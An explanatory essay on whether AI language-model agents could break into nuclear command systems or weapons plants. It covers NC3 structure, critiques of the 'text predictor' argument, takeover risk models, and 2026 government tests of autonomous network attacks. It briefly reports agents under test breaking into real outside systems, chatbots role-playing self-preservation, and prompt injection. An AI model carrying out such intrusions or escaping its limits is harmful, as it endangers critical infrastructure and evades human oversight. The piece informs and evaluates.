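# Could language models hack nuclear command systems or weapons facilities on their own?

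## How nuclear weapons are commanded and what an AI agent is

Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, consists of the sensors, networks, procedures and people a government uses to learn of a possible nuclear attack, decide what to do and send orders to the crews who hold the weapons. A language model, such as the one ChatGPT runs on, is an AI system that developers train first to predict the next piece of text and then to carry out tasks. Developers now connect language models to tools that operate computers, which raises the question of whether such a system could, on its own, break into NC3 or the sites that make and store nuclear weapons.

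Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, China, France, the United Kingdom, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. The United States has published far more than the others about how it commands them, so most of the detail available to outsiders is about the American system.

### From sensor to crew in the United States

The United States commands its nuclear weapons through many separate systems, known collectively as nuclear command, control, and communications (NC3). The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on NC3, a briefing for members of Congress, gives an estimate of 250 systems on the ground, in the air and in space. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025) counts more than 100 in the Air Force alone. *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026)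 describes a collection of systems that grew over decades without an overall design. Its links range from plain telephone lines to hardened satellites, and some of the infrastructure is commercial. Many components are still analog, and the military is now replacing them with digital ones. The weapons must always work when the President orders their use and never go off otherwise, and the system has to meet both requirements even though they are in tension.

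An attack with long-range missiles would activate the whole chain, starting with detection. Infrared satellites pick up a missile's heat within minutes of liftoff. Radars in California, Alaska, Massachusetts, Greenland and the United Kingdom then track it.

Assessment follows detection, and the two together make up early warning. *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*, a chapter of the Pentagon's public handbook on nuclear matters, describes assessment in four steps. First, sensors report an event. Staff then combine the sensor reports with each other and with intelligence. Automated displays show the result, and officers confirm it by voice with the sensor sites. Finally, the commander of NORAD, the joint US-Canadian air defense command, judges whether North America is under attack. The aim is to have evidence from two independent sources that rely on different physics, typically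 infrared and radar, so that a fault in one kind of sensor does not determine the assessment.

Officials consult by conference call. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) describes the process in a hypothetical first strike arising from a crisis with Russia. Participants examine the warning data in early conferences, coordinate the response in a missile attack conference as the evidence grows stronger, and oversee the sending of orders in a final one. The calls follow a script and link the President, the Secretary of Defense, the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the Pentagon's command center, and Strategic Command, the headquarters in Nebraska responsible for nuclear operations. The process can stop early. In 1979 an error with a training tape at NORAD led to a threat assessment conference, but the participants did not go on to a missile attack conference.

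The President alone decides whether to launch nuclear weapons. Advisers can give their views, but neither the military nor Congress can overrule the order, according to the Congressional Research Service. Officers must obey only legal orders, though doubts about legality would more probably lead to consultation and a changed order than to a refusal. A military aide carries a case, the "football", which reportedly holds prepared war plans. The President can pick one or, if there is time, ask Strategic Command for an alternative. A missile from Russian territory could arrive in around 30 minutes, and one from a submarine near the coast in half that time. Some analysts estimate that the President would have less than ten minutes to review the information and choose. That estimate assumes the President wants to retaliate before the warheads land. The President can also wait, since submarines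 at sea might survive an attack, or can order the first use of nuclear weapons without this time pressure.

To transmit the order, the President proves his identity with codes from a card and passes his choice to the Pentagon and Strategic Command. Staff there turn it into an Emergency Action Message, a short encrypted text, and send it simultaneously by radio, satellite, and very low frequency signals that reach submarines under water. If an attack destroys the command centers on the ground, aircraft can take over. The E-6B relays orders to submarines, and its crew can launch land-based missiles directly. The E-4B would carry the national leadership. The Department of Defense, the better authority on its own planes, describes an E-4B ready to take off within minutes, whereas Cortino and Murphy write that at least one is in the air at all times.

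In the last stage, crews in underground missile control centers, submarines and bombers check the message against codes and act on it under two-person rules. Electronic locks guard most of the weapons. Commanders can call bombers back, but nobody can recall or disable a land-based missile after launch.

This sequence covers only part of what NC3 does. Its five official functions include planning and force management, and force management includes training, deployment and maintenance. Many NC3 computers may therefore never carry a launch order, so an intruder could get into part of the system and still be far from reaching the President's message. It is also unclear where NC3 ends. Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, points out that official descriptions leave out the many ordinary military networks and sensors that feed into the nuclear enterprise or could connect to it.

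### What outsiders know about the other eight

Much of the American system is secret too. Hays notes that the rules for certifying NC3 equipment are classified and that no unclassified details exist on modern weapon locks. The public record for the other states is much thinner. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, call the structure of NC3 opaque and find that it varies significantly between states. In China the term refers mainly to the software of command-and-control systems, while the American definition covers the whole infrastructure for awareness, planning, decision and direction. The Nautilus Institute's *Synthesis Report–NC3 Systems and Strategic Stability* acknowledges that researchers outside these systems can make only modest claims about them.

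Scholars largely infer how states command their nuclear weapons. In *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?*, Narang (2019) uses each state's nuclear strategy to work out how it probably commands its forces and when its leaders give up physical control, so that whoever holds a weapon can use it. British missile submarines already carry everything their crews need to launch. Pakistan seems to keep its weapons in pieces and under tight central control in peacetime, but Narang hypothesizes that early in a crisis it would hand over the ability to use them, as would North Korea and perhaps India. China appears to wait as long as it can before handing over that ability. North Korea is rumored to have once relied on its mobile phone network to command its forces.

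One scholar offered these readings as hypotheses in 2019, and they could be wrong or out of date. They still show that a finding about American codes or communication links cannot be assumed to apply to Pakistan or North Korea.

### Four kinds of nuclear target

People use "nuclear systems" to mean at least four different things, and an intrusion into one may not involve the others.

NC3 carries information and orders. The orders direct the weapons and their delivery systems, which in the United States include Minuteman III missiles in silos, Trident II missiles on submarines, and the bombs and cruise missiles that B-52 and B-2 aircraft carry. Cortino and Murphy count these forces as part of NC3 because the system exists to reach them. Messages and warheads still pose different problems for an attacker, because they are in different places and have different protections.

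The laboratories and plants that design, build and maintain warheads are separate from nuclear command systems, and their computers do not send launch orders. In the United States, these sites are also outside the military. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on strategic nuclear forces, the National Nuclear Security Administration, a semi-autonomous agency of the Department of Energy, is responsible for modernizing warheads, while the Defense Department buys and runs the missiles, submarines and aircraft. A weapons laboratory has office computers with email and personnel files, like any large employer. A plant also has operational technology, meaning computers that run physical equipment such as pumps, furnaces or centrifuges.

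Civil nuclear plants generate electricity and hold no weapons. A power reactor cannot explode like a nuclear bomb, although serious damage to one can release radioactive material. A breach at a power company's reactor is an attack on energy infrastructure, even though the headlines are as alarming as those for a breach at a missile base.

### How a language model becomes an agent

A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. An agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The program uses tools to carry out the commands the model writes, then gives the model the results.

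Suppose someone asks an agent how many photographs in a folder date from 2019. The model first writes a command, as text, to list the folder's files with their dates. An ordinary program, separate from the model, recognizes the command and runs it. The computer returns an error because the folder's name begins with a capital letter and the command uses a small one. The program adds the error message to the text so far and feeds it all back to the model, which writes a corrected command. This one returns a list of 640 files. The model then writes a command to count the files from 2019, receives the result, 212, and tells the user.

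The user gave a goal but no steps, and each command depended on what the last one had returned, including the mistake. The same loop can run for three turns or many thousands, and several agents can work at once and exchange messages. What an agent can do at the start depends on the tools and permissions its operator provides. An agent with a search tool can read web pages, and one with a command line and a network connection can try most things that a person at that keyboard could. The operator may also require a person to approve each command before the program runs it, known as a human in the loop, or may let the agent work alone.

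Shanahan lists agents among the four developments he finds most worrying for nuclear operations, because they can take initiative, act without direct human intervention and learn over time. During a task, most agents learn only by adding to the record of commands and results that the model works from, and sometimes by saving notes for later, while the model itself stays fixed.

Much of the AI already near nuclear weapons differs from these agents. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), which summarizes a workshop of 30 specialists, reports that the United States uses "classic" AI to combine early-warning data from several command centers. This software follows rules that programmers wrote, and it uses neither a language model nor the kind of loop described above. Later that year, Shanahan saw no evidence that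 any nuclear state intends to put AI directly into its NC3. The two accounts probably differ more over what counts as AI than over the facts.

### What "hack" can mean, and who is responsible

A report that somebody "hacked" a nuclear system could describe any of five outcomes.

1. Stealing data. An intruder copies warhead designs, staff records or a map of a network and changes nothing. The harm may come later: Narang points out that an adversary who had mapped a state's NC3 could perhaps neutralize its entire nuclear force in a war.

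2. Disrupting a system. A radar feed drops out, a production line stops, or an order fails to arrive. In NC3 this threatens the demand that the weapons always work when the President wants them to.

3. Faking a warning. False evidence of an attack enters at the stage of detection or assessment. Any launch that followed would come from the real President, through the proper procedure, with valid codes.

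4. Forging a launch order. Crews receive a message that passes for the President's although he never sent it.

5. Setting off a weapon. A nuclear explosion takes place. A forged order leads to one only if crews carry it out and the weapon's own safeguards release it; the alternative is to act on the weapon directly, without the crews.

The five do not apply equally to the four kinds of target. All four have data worth stealing and equipment that can fail. Attack warnings and launch orders, however, pass only through NC3. A weapon can be set off only among the forces, at storage sites and, arguably, at the plants where workers assemble and dismantle warheads. At a power station, only theft and disruption are possible, and the worst disruption would be a release of radioactive material.

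Incidents with the same outcome can differ in who is responsible. An AI may act on its own initiative, breaking in without any person telling it to attack, either as a step toward some other task or in pursuit of something its developers never intended. A person, such as a criminal or an intelligence officer, may attack with AI by pointing an agent at a target and letting it do the technical work. Or a state may give AI a role in its own nuclear system, from sorting intelligence reports to automated retaliation. When that role involves delegation, meaning that people decide to give a machine authority that a person used to hold, the machine does not need to break in anywhere.

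At the Federation of American Scientists' workshop, some participants worried that autonomous agents could take over the nuclear command system, though one suggested that an agent might take over and prevent a launch. According to the workshop's summary, hackers working for states and other groups are likely to use AI to become more efficient. Most of the discussion was about how the United States might choose to use AI itself, especially in software to help leaders make decisions.

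A person can start an attack that an agent then extends on its own. For example, a criminal might send an agent to attack one company, and the agent might go on to attack a weapons laboratory without being asked. The same outcome can also have different causes. A false missile warning could come from an agent that nobody had told to interfere, from a foreign intelligence service using an agent, or from software that the state itself had installed to read its radar data.

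## The argument that text predictors cannot threaten nuclear weapons

Some people think the question is mistaken because a large language model (LLM) predicts text, and text does not launch missiles. The economics blogger Noah Smith made this case most clearly in *LLMs are not going to destroy the human race*, published in March 2023, a few months after ChatGPT came out. In response to people who feared that AI would soon kill everyone, Smith listed six ways humanity could die quickly, starting with nuclear war, and found no plausible way for an LLM to cause any of them.

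### The argument in six steps

Smith did not number his premises, but for nuclear weapons they come to this:

1. A language model only produces text.
2. It runs only when a person prompts it.
3. Weapons and robots do not act on text.
4. A language model could therefore do harm only through people, by persuading them to do something terrible or teaching them how.
5. Cults, despots and search engines can already persuade and teach people, so the added risk is small.
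6. Putting a chatbot in charge of launching the weapons would be too foolish to expect.

Smith argued that people overrate chatbots because they assume a good conversation has a humanlike mind behind it, much as someone fooled by the old gag of a fake hand in a sleeve assumes there is an arm. He pictured the man with the launch codes typing "Hey Bing, should I launch the nukes?" into Microsoft's chatbot. He granted that a government might give some kind of AI control of its weapons. But he expected that AI to be a numerical algorithm that neither read nor wrote paragraphs, so he did not think language models made the danger any worse.

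Engineers can check the first three steps, which are about machines, but the last two are about how people and governments behave, so even complete knowledge of a language model's internals could not settle them.

### What the training objective leaves open

Other writers have relied almost entirely on the first step. John Arquilla and Peter Denning, professors at the US Naval Postgraduate School, proposed in The National Interest's *Large Language Models Are Small-Minded* that people say "statistical model of language" instead, because predictions of extinction then sound silly. They did worry about nuclear escalation, but as the result of an AI arms race between the great powers. Cal Newport, a computer scientist who writes about technology, wrote in *My Thoughts on ChatGPT* that language models are "incapable of hatching diabolical plans". All three infer what a model could cause from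 how it works or the task it learned.

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens w₁ … wₙ, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The computer scientist Murray Shanahan, with McDonell and Reynolds, writes this as P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ) in *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023). During training, a program checks these probabilities against the token that came next and adjusts the numbers inside the model to make that token more likely, repeating this billions of times. To write something, the program picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the end of the sequence and repeats.

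How a model predicts text does not determine what happens to the text afterward. For example, a one-line command that deletes every file in a folder does nothing when printed in a novel. In a chat window, it is advice that the user may or may not follow. If a program passes it to a computer's command line, the computer deletes the files. The model may have done the same calculations in all three cases. It will also tend to write commands that work, because its training text includes a lot of computer code, and most published code runs.

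Later in the same month as Smith's essay, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, agreed in *ChatGPT plugins* (2023) that language models on their own can only "emit text", and that following any instructions in the text takes "another process". It then announced several such processes. One ran Python programs that the model had written, another browsed the web, and others connected ChatGPT to companies such as Expedia and Instacart. OpenAI cut the Python tool off from the internet and prevented the browser from submitting forms. Its testers had found that plugins without safeguards could send fraudulent emails and get around safety restrictions. These precautions would have been unnecessary if learning to predict text made a program harmless.

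This argument is closely related to an error that Millière and Buckner (2024) call the Redescription Fallacy in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*. A critic commits it by describing a system in low-level terms, such as "next-token prediction", and concluding that it cannot have some higher-level ability. By the same reasoning, a piano could not produce harmony because it is only hammers striking strings. Millière and Buckner discuss cognitive abilities, but the reasoning has the same gap when applied to hacking, since it still needs separate evidence that a system of this kind cannot break into a computer. Identifying the fallacy does not prove that a language model can hack anything, which only tests of trained models can show.

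A more serious objection than Smith's is that the training objective might limit how good a model gets. The 2024 paper *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* reports that models trained this way can fail even on the kind of problem in their training data, and that a model may predict well but plan poorly. An intruder who cannot plan will not get far into a defended network. But this is a claim about skill, and it might not hold for the next model.

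Today's language models are also trained to do more than predict text. The journalist Kelsey Piper, in The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026), demonstrates pure text prediction with GPT-2, an old OpenAI model with no further training. She asked it who was president in 1880. Instead of answering, it continued her words as if they came from the middle of a history book, and made up the history. Newer models answer because developers train them further, to follow instructions and to produce responses that people or automatic checks rate highly. One of Piper's readers objected that a model is still a next-token predictor after this training, with a different set of probabilities. That is correct, but it makes no difference to the nuclear question, because a system that predicts the tokens of a working attack and runs them has carried out the attack.

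The blogger Scott Alexander argues in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026) that objections like this one confuse the process that shaped a system with what the system does. Evolution shaped people to survive and reproduce, yet a person solving an equation is not thinking about sex. He also cites research from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, on how Claude predicts where a line of text will break, a literal case of next-token prediction. The researchers found that Claude tracks its position in the line with helix-shaped structures in six dimensions, which it rotates to compare numbers. Nobody designed this method or could have guessed it from the training objective.

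### Who starts it, and who is in charge

Smith's second step is true in that somebody still has to start an agent. He added in 2023 that leaving a language model running all the time would be expensive and would probably just produce "reams and reams of text". In an agent's loop, however, each result serves as the next prompt, so the person may supply only the first one.

Piper got her copy of GPT-2 by asking Claude for an old model, not trained for chat, that would run easily on her laptop. Claude picked one and installed it within five minutes. In another window, Claude was changing the code of a video game for her. When the game crashed, she mentioned a screenshot on her desktop, and Claude found it, read the error message and fixed the problem while she did her own work. Both tasks were harmless and she had asked for them, but she had not chosen the steps. The person who starts an agent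 may not foresee the steps either. In 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that agents under test had broken into real outside systems.

The second step rests on the idea that a language model has no wants, which many people find more convincing than the point about prompts. Murray Shanahan and colleagues largely agree. In their view, a chatbot that talks about saving itself is playing a character, as an improvising actor does, and has no agenda of its own. They find little comfort in this, because once such a system can send email or use a bank account, its role-played actions have real effects. A user who has sent real money to a real account is no better off for knowing that the chatbot was playing a part. The AI that turns on humanity is also a stock character in the stories that models train on. Shanahan and colleagues were writing about models before their later training, and said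 it was unclear how far that training would change the picture. Whether a model has wants or only acts as if it does would hardly matter to a nuclear operator, who would lose a radar feed either way if the model cut it off.

### Whether machines act on text

The third step rests partly on a confusion about the word "text". Smith had in mind paragraphs of English, and he was right that a robot does not act on a paragraph unless someone builds it to. But by March 2023 engineers had a system descended from a language model that could operate a robot and follow directions. More importantly, factory machines take commands from software, and a command is a string of characters or numbers that a language model can write. The same is true of the operational technology in a plant that makes warhead parts.

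Even the American launch order, the Emergency Action Message, is a short piece of text. Codes, separate networks, old analog equipment and human crews protect the missiles from a language model. These protections would work the same way against a human hacker, and describing a language model as a text predictor does not make them any stronger.

Smith did consider an AI break-in, though not at a nuclear site. He quoted a scenario in which AI systems rob a bank and disguise their internet addresses, and replied that language models could not do this "unless that's exactly what we build and train them to do". Developers have since built and trained them to operate computers in general, which covers much of what the robbery would require. The argument's fourth step therefore fails too. Language models could still cause harm by persuading or teaching people, but those with tools can also act on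 a computer directly.

### Smith's revision

Smith changed his mind in early 2026. In *Updated thoughts on AI risk*, he writes that he was probably right about the language models of early 2023, which could only talk to people. He thinks his earlier essay would still be correct if he had written "chatbots" instead of "LLMs". A chatbot is one type of user interface, and people can use the underlying language model for much else.

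He says he missed that "code is just a language", and an easier one to learn than English, since a computer can check whether a program works. He had not foreseen vibe-coding, in which a person describes some software and an AI writes it from start to finish. In his defense, he notes that vibe-coding required technical advances that did not exist in early 2023, above all reinforcement learning with automatic checks on the answers.

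This is a fair correction, but Smith draws too sharp a line between chatbots and language models. ChatGPT was a chatbot, yet OpenAI gave it a tool for running code in the same month as his first essay. Models could already write code then, and Arquilla and Denning recommended ChatGPT for first drafts of it. The models of 2023 were mostly too unreliable to run for long without a person correcting them, but this was a limit on their skill at the time, though Smith had presented it as inherent to language models.

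Smith's new fears are about software that can affect the physical world. In one scenario, AI writes all the code in tractors, harvesters and food plants, and could then starve people by pushing a malicious update or hacking in. He ranks this below his main fear, engineered viruses, because there are many competing AIs and farmers could probably use another one to repair the damage. He imagines a terrorist who strips the safeguards from an advanced AI, has it design a hundred viruses in simulation, and then has it write a program to hack into automated laboratories around the world and produce them. He says he does not know whether this is possible.

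He still thinks a robot uprising is distant, because an AI could do without people only if it controlled mining, chip factories, data centers and robot manufacturing, and robots are still crude. He also expects that an AI capable of all that would recognize that peaceful coexistence serves it better than genocide. He reprints his 2023 list with nuclear war at the top but does not discuss nuclear command again, so it is unclear whether he still finds the "Hey Bing" scenario absurd.

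However, Smith has given up the premise that machines do not act on what a language model writes, which was his reason for thinking it could not reach the missiles. If a language model can write a program that takes over a virology laboratory or a tractor, a missile can be safer than a tractor only because people have defended it better. Smith has since grown more worried, and in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (September 2026) he wanted to make skeptics "properly scared".

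### Two reassurances from 2024

Between Smith's two essays, other researchers, including some at the University of Bath and the Technical University of Darmstadt, gave more careful reasons for calm. The Bath and Darmstadt researchers disputed the idea of emergent abilities. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) uses this term for abilities that larger models have and smaller ones lack, which therefore can't be predicted by extrapolating from smaller models. If planning or deception could appear in this way, the next model might be dangerous without warning.

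Researchers led by Iryna Gurevych tested language models in thousands of experiments on tasks the models had not met before. The University of Bath's *AI poses no existential threat to humanity* (2024) says the team could explain the results by a combination of memory, skill with language and in-context learning (picking up a task from instructions or a few examples in the prompt), without any new ability. It also says that language models cannot master new skills without explicit instruction, and so remain "inherently controllable, predictable and safe". New Atlas (2024), a technology news site, opened its report on the research with the plot of a 1970 film about a computer that runs the American nuclear arsenal and turns on its makers. Gurevych was more cautious than the university's headline, saying the results did not mean that AI was no threat at all.

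Even if the team was right about where the abilities come from, it does not follow that the models are safe, because anyone who can give instructions to an obedient program can control it. A thief could tell an agent to break into a weapons laboratory's computers. The instructions may not even come from the person running the agent. In 2023, OpenAI's testers showed that plugins were vulnerable to prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in material the model will read.

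The researchers also wrongly predicted that language models were highly unlikely to gain complex reasoning skills as they grew. By late 2026, AI systems had proved theorems that mathematicians had been unable to prove for decades. Whether such abilities count as "emergent" now depends mostly on how the term is defined. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field, notes that people often use the term for in-context learning, which the Bath and Darmstadt team had offered as the alternative to emergence.

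Seth Baum, of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, took a different approach and did not treat text prediction as a guarantee of anything. Baum (2024), in *Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models*, asked what an AI would need in order to take over the world, and compared that with what the models of the day could do. From earlier writing on the subject he took six capabilities: improving its own intelligence (C1), strategizing (C2), manipulating people (C3), hacking (C4), inventing technology (C5) and making money or running parts of the economy (C6). The seventh condition, C7, is a goal whose pursuit would end in catastrophe. He then wrote the risk R as

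R = P_T(C1, …, C6) × P_K(C7)

P_T is the probability that the AI would be able to take over, and P_K is the probability that it would then do so with catastrophic results. Baum did not put numbers into the formula, and he warned that the seven conditions might be neither necessary nor sufficient. He judged P_T to be low, perhaps very low, for the models he examined.

Language models were weakest at strategizing. In one test, researchers asked GPT-4 for a sentence that still makes sense with its words in reverse order, as "Alice likes Bob" does. It offered "We need both to survive", which reverses to "Survive to both need we". Baum found many studies in which people used language models as hacking tools, but said the models would need further abilities to carry out hacking operations by themselves. He recommended watching all seven conditions for change. He wrote that it would be a "much bigger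 concern" if language models came to do most of the leading research on language models.

Much of that assessment is now out of date. Agents can now act as hackers rather than just as hacking tools, at least in tests, where the best can take over a hardened simulated company network unaided. AI also writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, though people still direct much of the research. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (November 2026), Smith reported that almost every discussion of AI safety he came across was about AI improving itself, which is Baum's first condition. Baum's method has held up better than his conclusion, because he said in advance which changes should cause alarm, and some of them have happened.

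Baum also set a much higher bar than a nuclear incident would require, since taking over the world means overcoming everyone who tries to stop it. Copying warhead designs from a laboratory or knocking out a single radar site takes some hacking skill and might take little else on Baum's list. He discussed nuclear war as a possible result of trying to prevent a takeover. He warned that bombing data centers to enforce a ban on advanced models, as the AI critic Eliezer Yudkowsky had suggested, could make nuclear war more likely.

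Skeptics have since made stronger arguments. In *Will AI Harm Us?* (October 2026), the writer Gus Skorburg argued that AI takeover is unlikely for now because agents are far more capable than they are reliable. Unreliability could matter a great deal inside a nuclear network, where one mistake might alert the defenders. It matters less to an attacker who can keep trying to breach the outer defenses after a thousand failures. Skorburg does not expect the gap between capability and reliability to last forever.

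### What survives

Three of Smith's six steps do not hold for an agent with tools: that a language model can only talk, that machines do not act on text, and that all harm must therefore pass through people. A person still has to start the agent, but we can infer little from that about how far it will go. His claims about people are stronger.

Nobody has properly tested the fifth step, that language models add little to the persuasion and teaching already available. Smith reasoned that if a cult leader or a bribe could set off a superweapon, somebody would eventually manage it without AI. That is a good reason to make command systems robust against human error and madness, as he recommended, but it does not show that the added risk is small, because the risk also depends on the number of attempts. Suppose, for illustration, that one deceptive message has a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting a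 guard to break the rules. The chance of at least one success would be about 1% in 100 independent attempts and about 63% in 10,000.

Real attempts would not be independent, as Smith also pointed out. A model that first talked people into causing smaller disasters would put everyone on guard. But institutions may not react to early warnings, and Smith's later wish to frighten the skeptics suggests he no longer counts on them to do so.

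He supposed that a chatbot could teach only what a determined search of the literature would turn up. His 2026 essay contains evidence against this, at least for biology. On a difficult test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories, OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8%, while virologists with doctorates averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties. This result can't be applied to warheads, because someone who knows how to build a bomb still needs plutonium.

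Developments in AI have done least to weaken the last step of the argument, that no government would be foolish enough to let a chatbot decide on a launch. This is a forecast about governments, and so far there is no public sign that any of them plans to do it. Smith did come to believe in 2026 that economic pressure will remove people from the process wherever data is plentiful, a computer can verify the results and there are no physical obstacles. A launch decision meets none of these conditions. There are no records of past nuclear exchanges to learn from, and no one can check the answer beforehand. The pressure on nuclear commanders comes instead from having only minutes to decide, which Smith's argument did not cover.

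## What AI agents can break into unaided

In the British government's hardest test of AI hacking so far, two OpenAI models took over a well-protected simulated company network every time they were able to finish. But nobody was watching the network for intruders, and a mistake in its setup gave the models a head start.

### Single flaws and whole networks

In the simplest hacking tests, called capture-the-flag challenges, testers hide a piece of text, the "flag", in a single system where only someone who exploits a weakness can read it. A program can check the answer, so testers can run many attempts. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has tracked AI models' hacking skills since 2023. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, no model could complete an expert-level challenge before April 2025. A year later, Claude Mythos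 Preview, an Anthropic model, succeeded 73% of the time.

AISI also turns results like these into a "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes with a given reliability. It measures length by how long a human expert would take. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had an estimated 80% chance of success on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, the best models' horizons follow an exponential curve:

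H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/T)

H₀ is the horizon at the start, t is the number of months since then, and T is the doubling time. In November 2025 AISI estimated T at 8 months, which multiplies the horizon by 2.8 in a year. By February 2026 it had lowered its estimate to 4.7 months, which multiplies the horizon by 5.9 in a year. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both curves.

The scale is less reliable for the longest tasks. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and AISI relies on experts' estimates of how long most of the tasks take instead of timing people doing them. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, so they can no longer be used to find the limit of its ability.

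A real break-in also takes many steps, and each depends on the ones before. If an agent has a 95% chance of success at each of 32 steps and cannot retry, its chance of completing them all is about 19% (0.95³²). At 99% per step, it is 72%. Agents can usually retry, but retrying takes time and might alert someone on a defended network.

Testers measure whether an agent can complete the whole chain of steps in an attack by using cyber ranges, which are simulated networks of computers, accounts and shared services. The agent has to find its own way from a starting point to a goal. In his February 2025 talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem explained that AISI had moved toward ranges because capture-the-flag challenges were too simple and unrealistic, and represented defenders' monitoring poorly. He wanted ranges to have several operating systems, a realistic layout and some defensive tools.

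Even so, a range has no employees who might pick bad passwords or notice something odd, and it rarely has security staff. Many ranges also start the agent inside the network. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a benchmark that measures how well agents turn a first foothold into wider control, criticizes earlier tests of this stage for using small networks or fixed attack paths. If the designers have planted a route, a successful attack is always possible, which may not be true of a real network.

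### From a weak network to a hardened one

AISI's cyber range The Last Ones simulates a small, weakly defended company network. The attack takes 32 steps, from initial reconnaissance to full control, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. By May a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed the full attack in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 had done so in 3 of 10.

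The agents in these runs already had access to the network. Nobody was defending it, and the agents were not penalized for actions that would have set off security alerts. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, vulnerable networks once it had access, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

AISI then built harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ that advises British organizations on computer security. The hardest is Zero Energy, the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the designers worked out the likely threats, had the security design reviewed and did not deliberately include a way to break in.

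*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes the network, which has three separate parts for corporate, management and research computers. Administrators have a dedicated workstation, internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and software on the machines looks for attacks. The agent started on a computer connected to the network, without a network account. AISI gave it the objective of gaining administrative control of the Windows systems in the research part, and no further guidance.

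AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, reports that both Astra models solved Zero Energy in every completed run and that the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra finished all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra finished 11, and an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The five hours in the headline of Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) can only describe an unusually fast run.

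Both models did original security research. They formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen models do this on its earlier ranges.

Twelve successes in twelve runs is strong evidence of a high success rate on this one network. If the true rate were below about 78%, a perfect score would occur less than 5% of the time, assuming the runs were independent. The result is much weaker evidence about other networks, because every run attacked the same one.

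Several conditions made the attack easier than it would be in reality:

- AISI had turned off the safeguards that make the models refuse to help with hacking.
- No person or AI responded to the attack. The protective software ran automatically, but no security team read its alerts.
- A misconfigured router let the agent reach protected internal services without first breaking into the machines that face outward.
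- AISI had switched off one group of Windows protections because they did not work well in the simulation.
- The systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onward.

The router mistake matters a good deal for an attack from outside, since the models did not have to break through the outer layer as AISI had intended. The missing security team probably matters more, because without one the models did not have to avoid detection in Zero Energy. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation of the same model, includes separate tests of this skill, called evasion. GPT-6 Astra scored 52% on them and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%, so the newer model had hardly improved.

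Irregular's other scores show why testing on ranges is useful. GPT-5.6 Sol, the older model, failed Zero Energy every time, although its other scores would have predicted a result only slightly worse than GPT-6 Astra's. Sol averaged 94% on individual network attack tasks and 85% on finding and exploiting flaws, while Astra averaged 100% on both.

AISI gave the agents no human help, and it expects that a person steering them, a larger budget or better software around the model could each improve the results.

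### Networks that run machinery

A plant that makes warhead parts has operational technology as well as office and laboratory computers like those of the research company in Zero Energy. AISI has a range for this too, called Cooling Tower, and models did worse on it at first. Mythos Preview failed to complete it in April 2026, but it got stuck in the part with ordinary computers, so the failure is weak evidence of how it would have handled the industrial part. By May, the newer version had finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, half its success rate on The Last Ones. Cooling Tower was also small and undefended, and the agent again started with access.

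Booz Allen, a large American defense contractor, got more striking results in its own industrial laboratory. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that AI models met every objective in eight scenarios. They found their way around unfamiliar industrial systems, adapted when blocked, and moved physical equipment. They took just over 16 minutes to get from a foothold at the network's edge to the control network.

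Sixteen minutes is fast enough to matter even where a security team is on guard, because the team may need longer than that to read an alert and decide what to do. But the timing began after the outer defenses had failed, and the laboratory was isolated from any working plant. A real plant also has mechanical safety devices and operators who can operate valves by hand.

People can also get a model's help with part of an attack. *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* (Jones, 2026) describes a report in which Claude helped develop attack strategies against controllers, the small computers that water utilities and other industries use to switch pumps and valves.

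There is less evidence on operational technology than on office networks, but it supports the same conclusion. Industrial equipment is not too obscure for language models. Nuclear weapons plants may have more unusual equipment than the laboratories did, and none of these results covers that equipment.

### Flaws that nobody knew about

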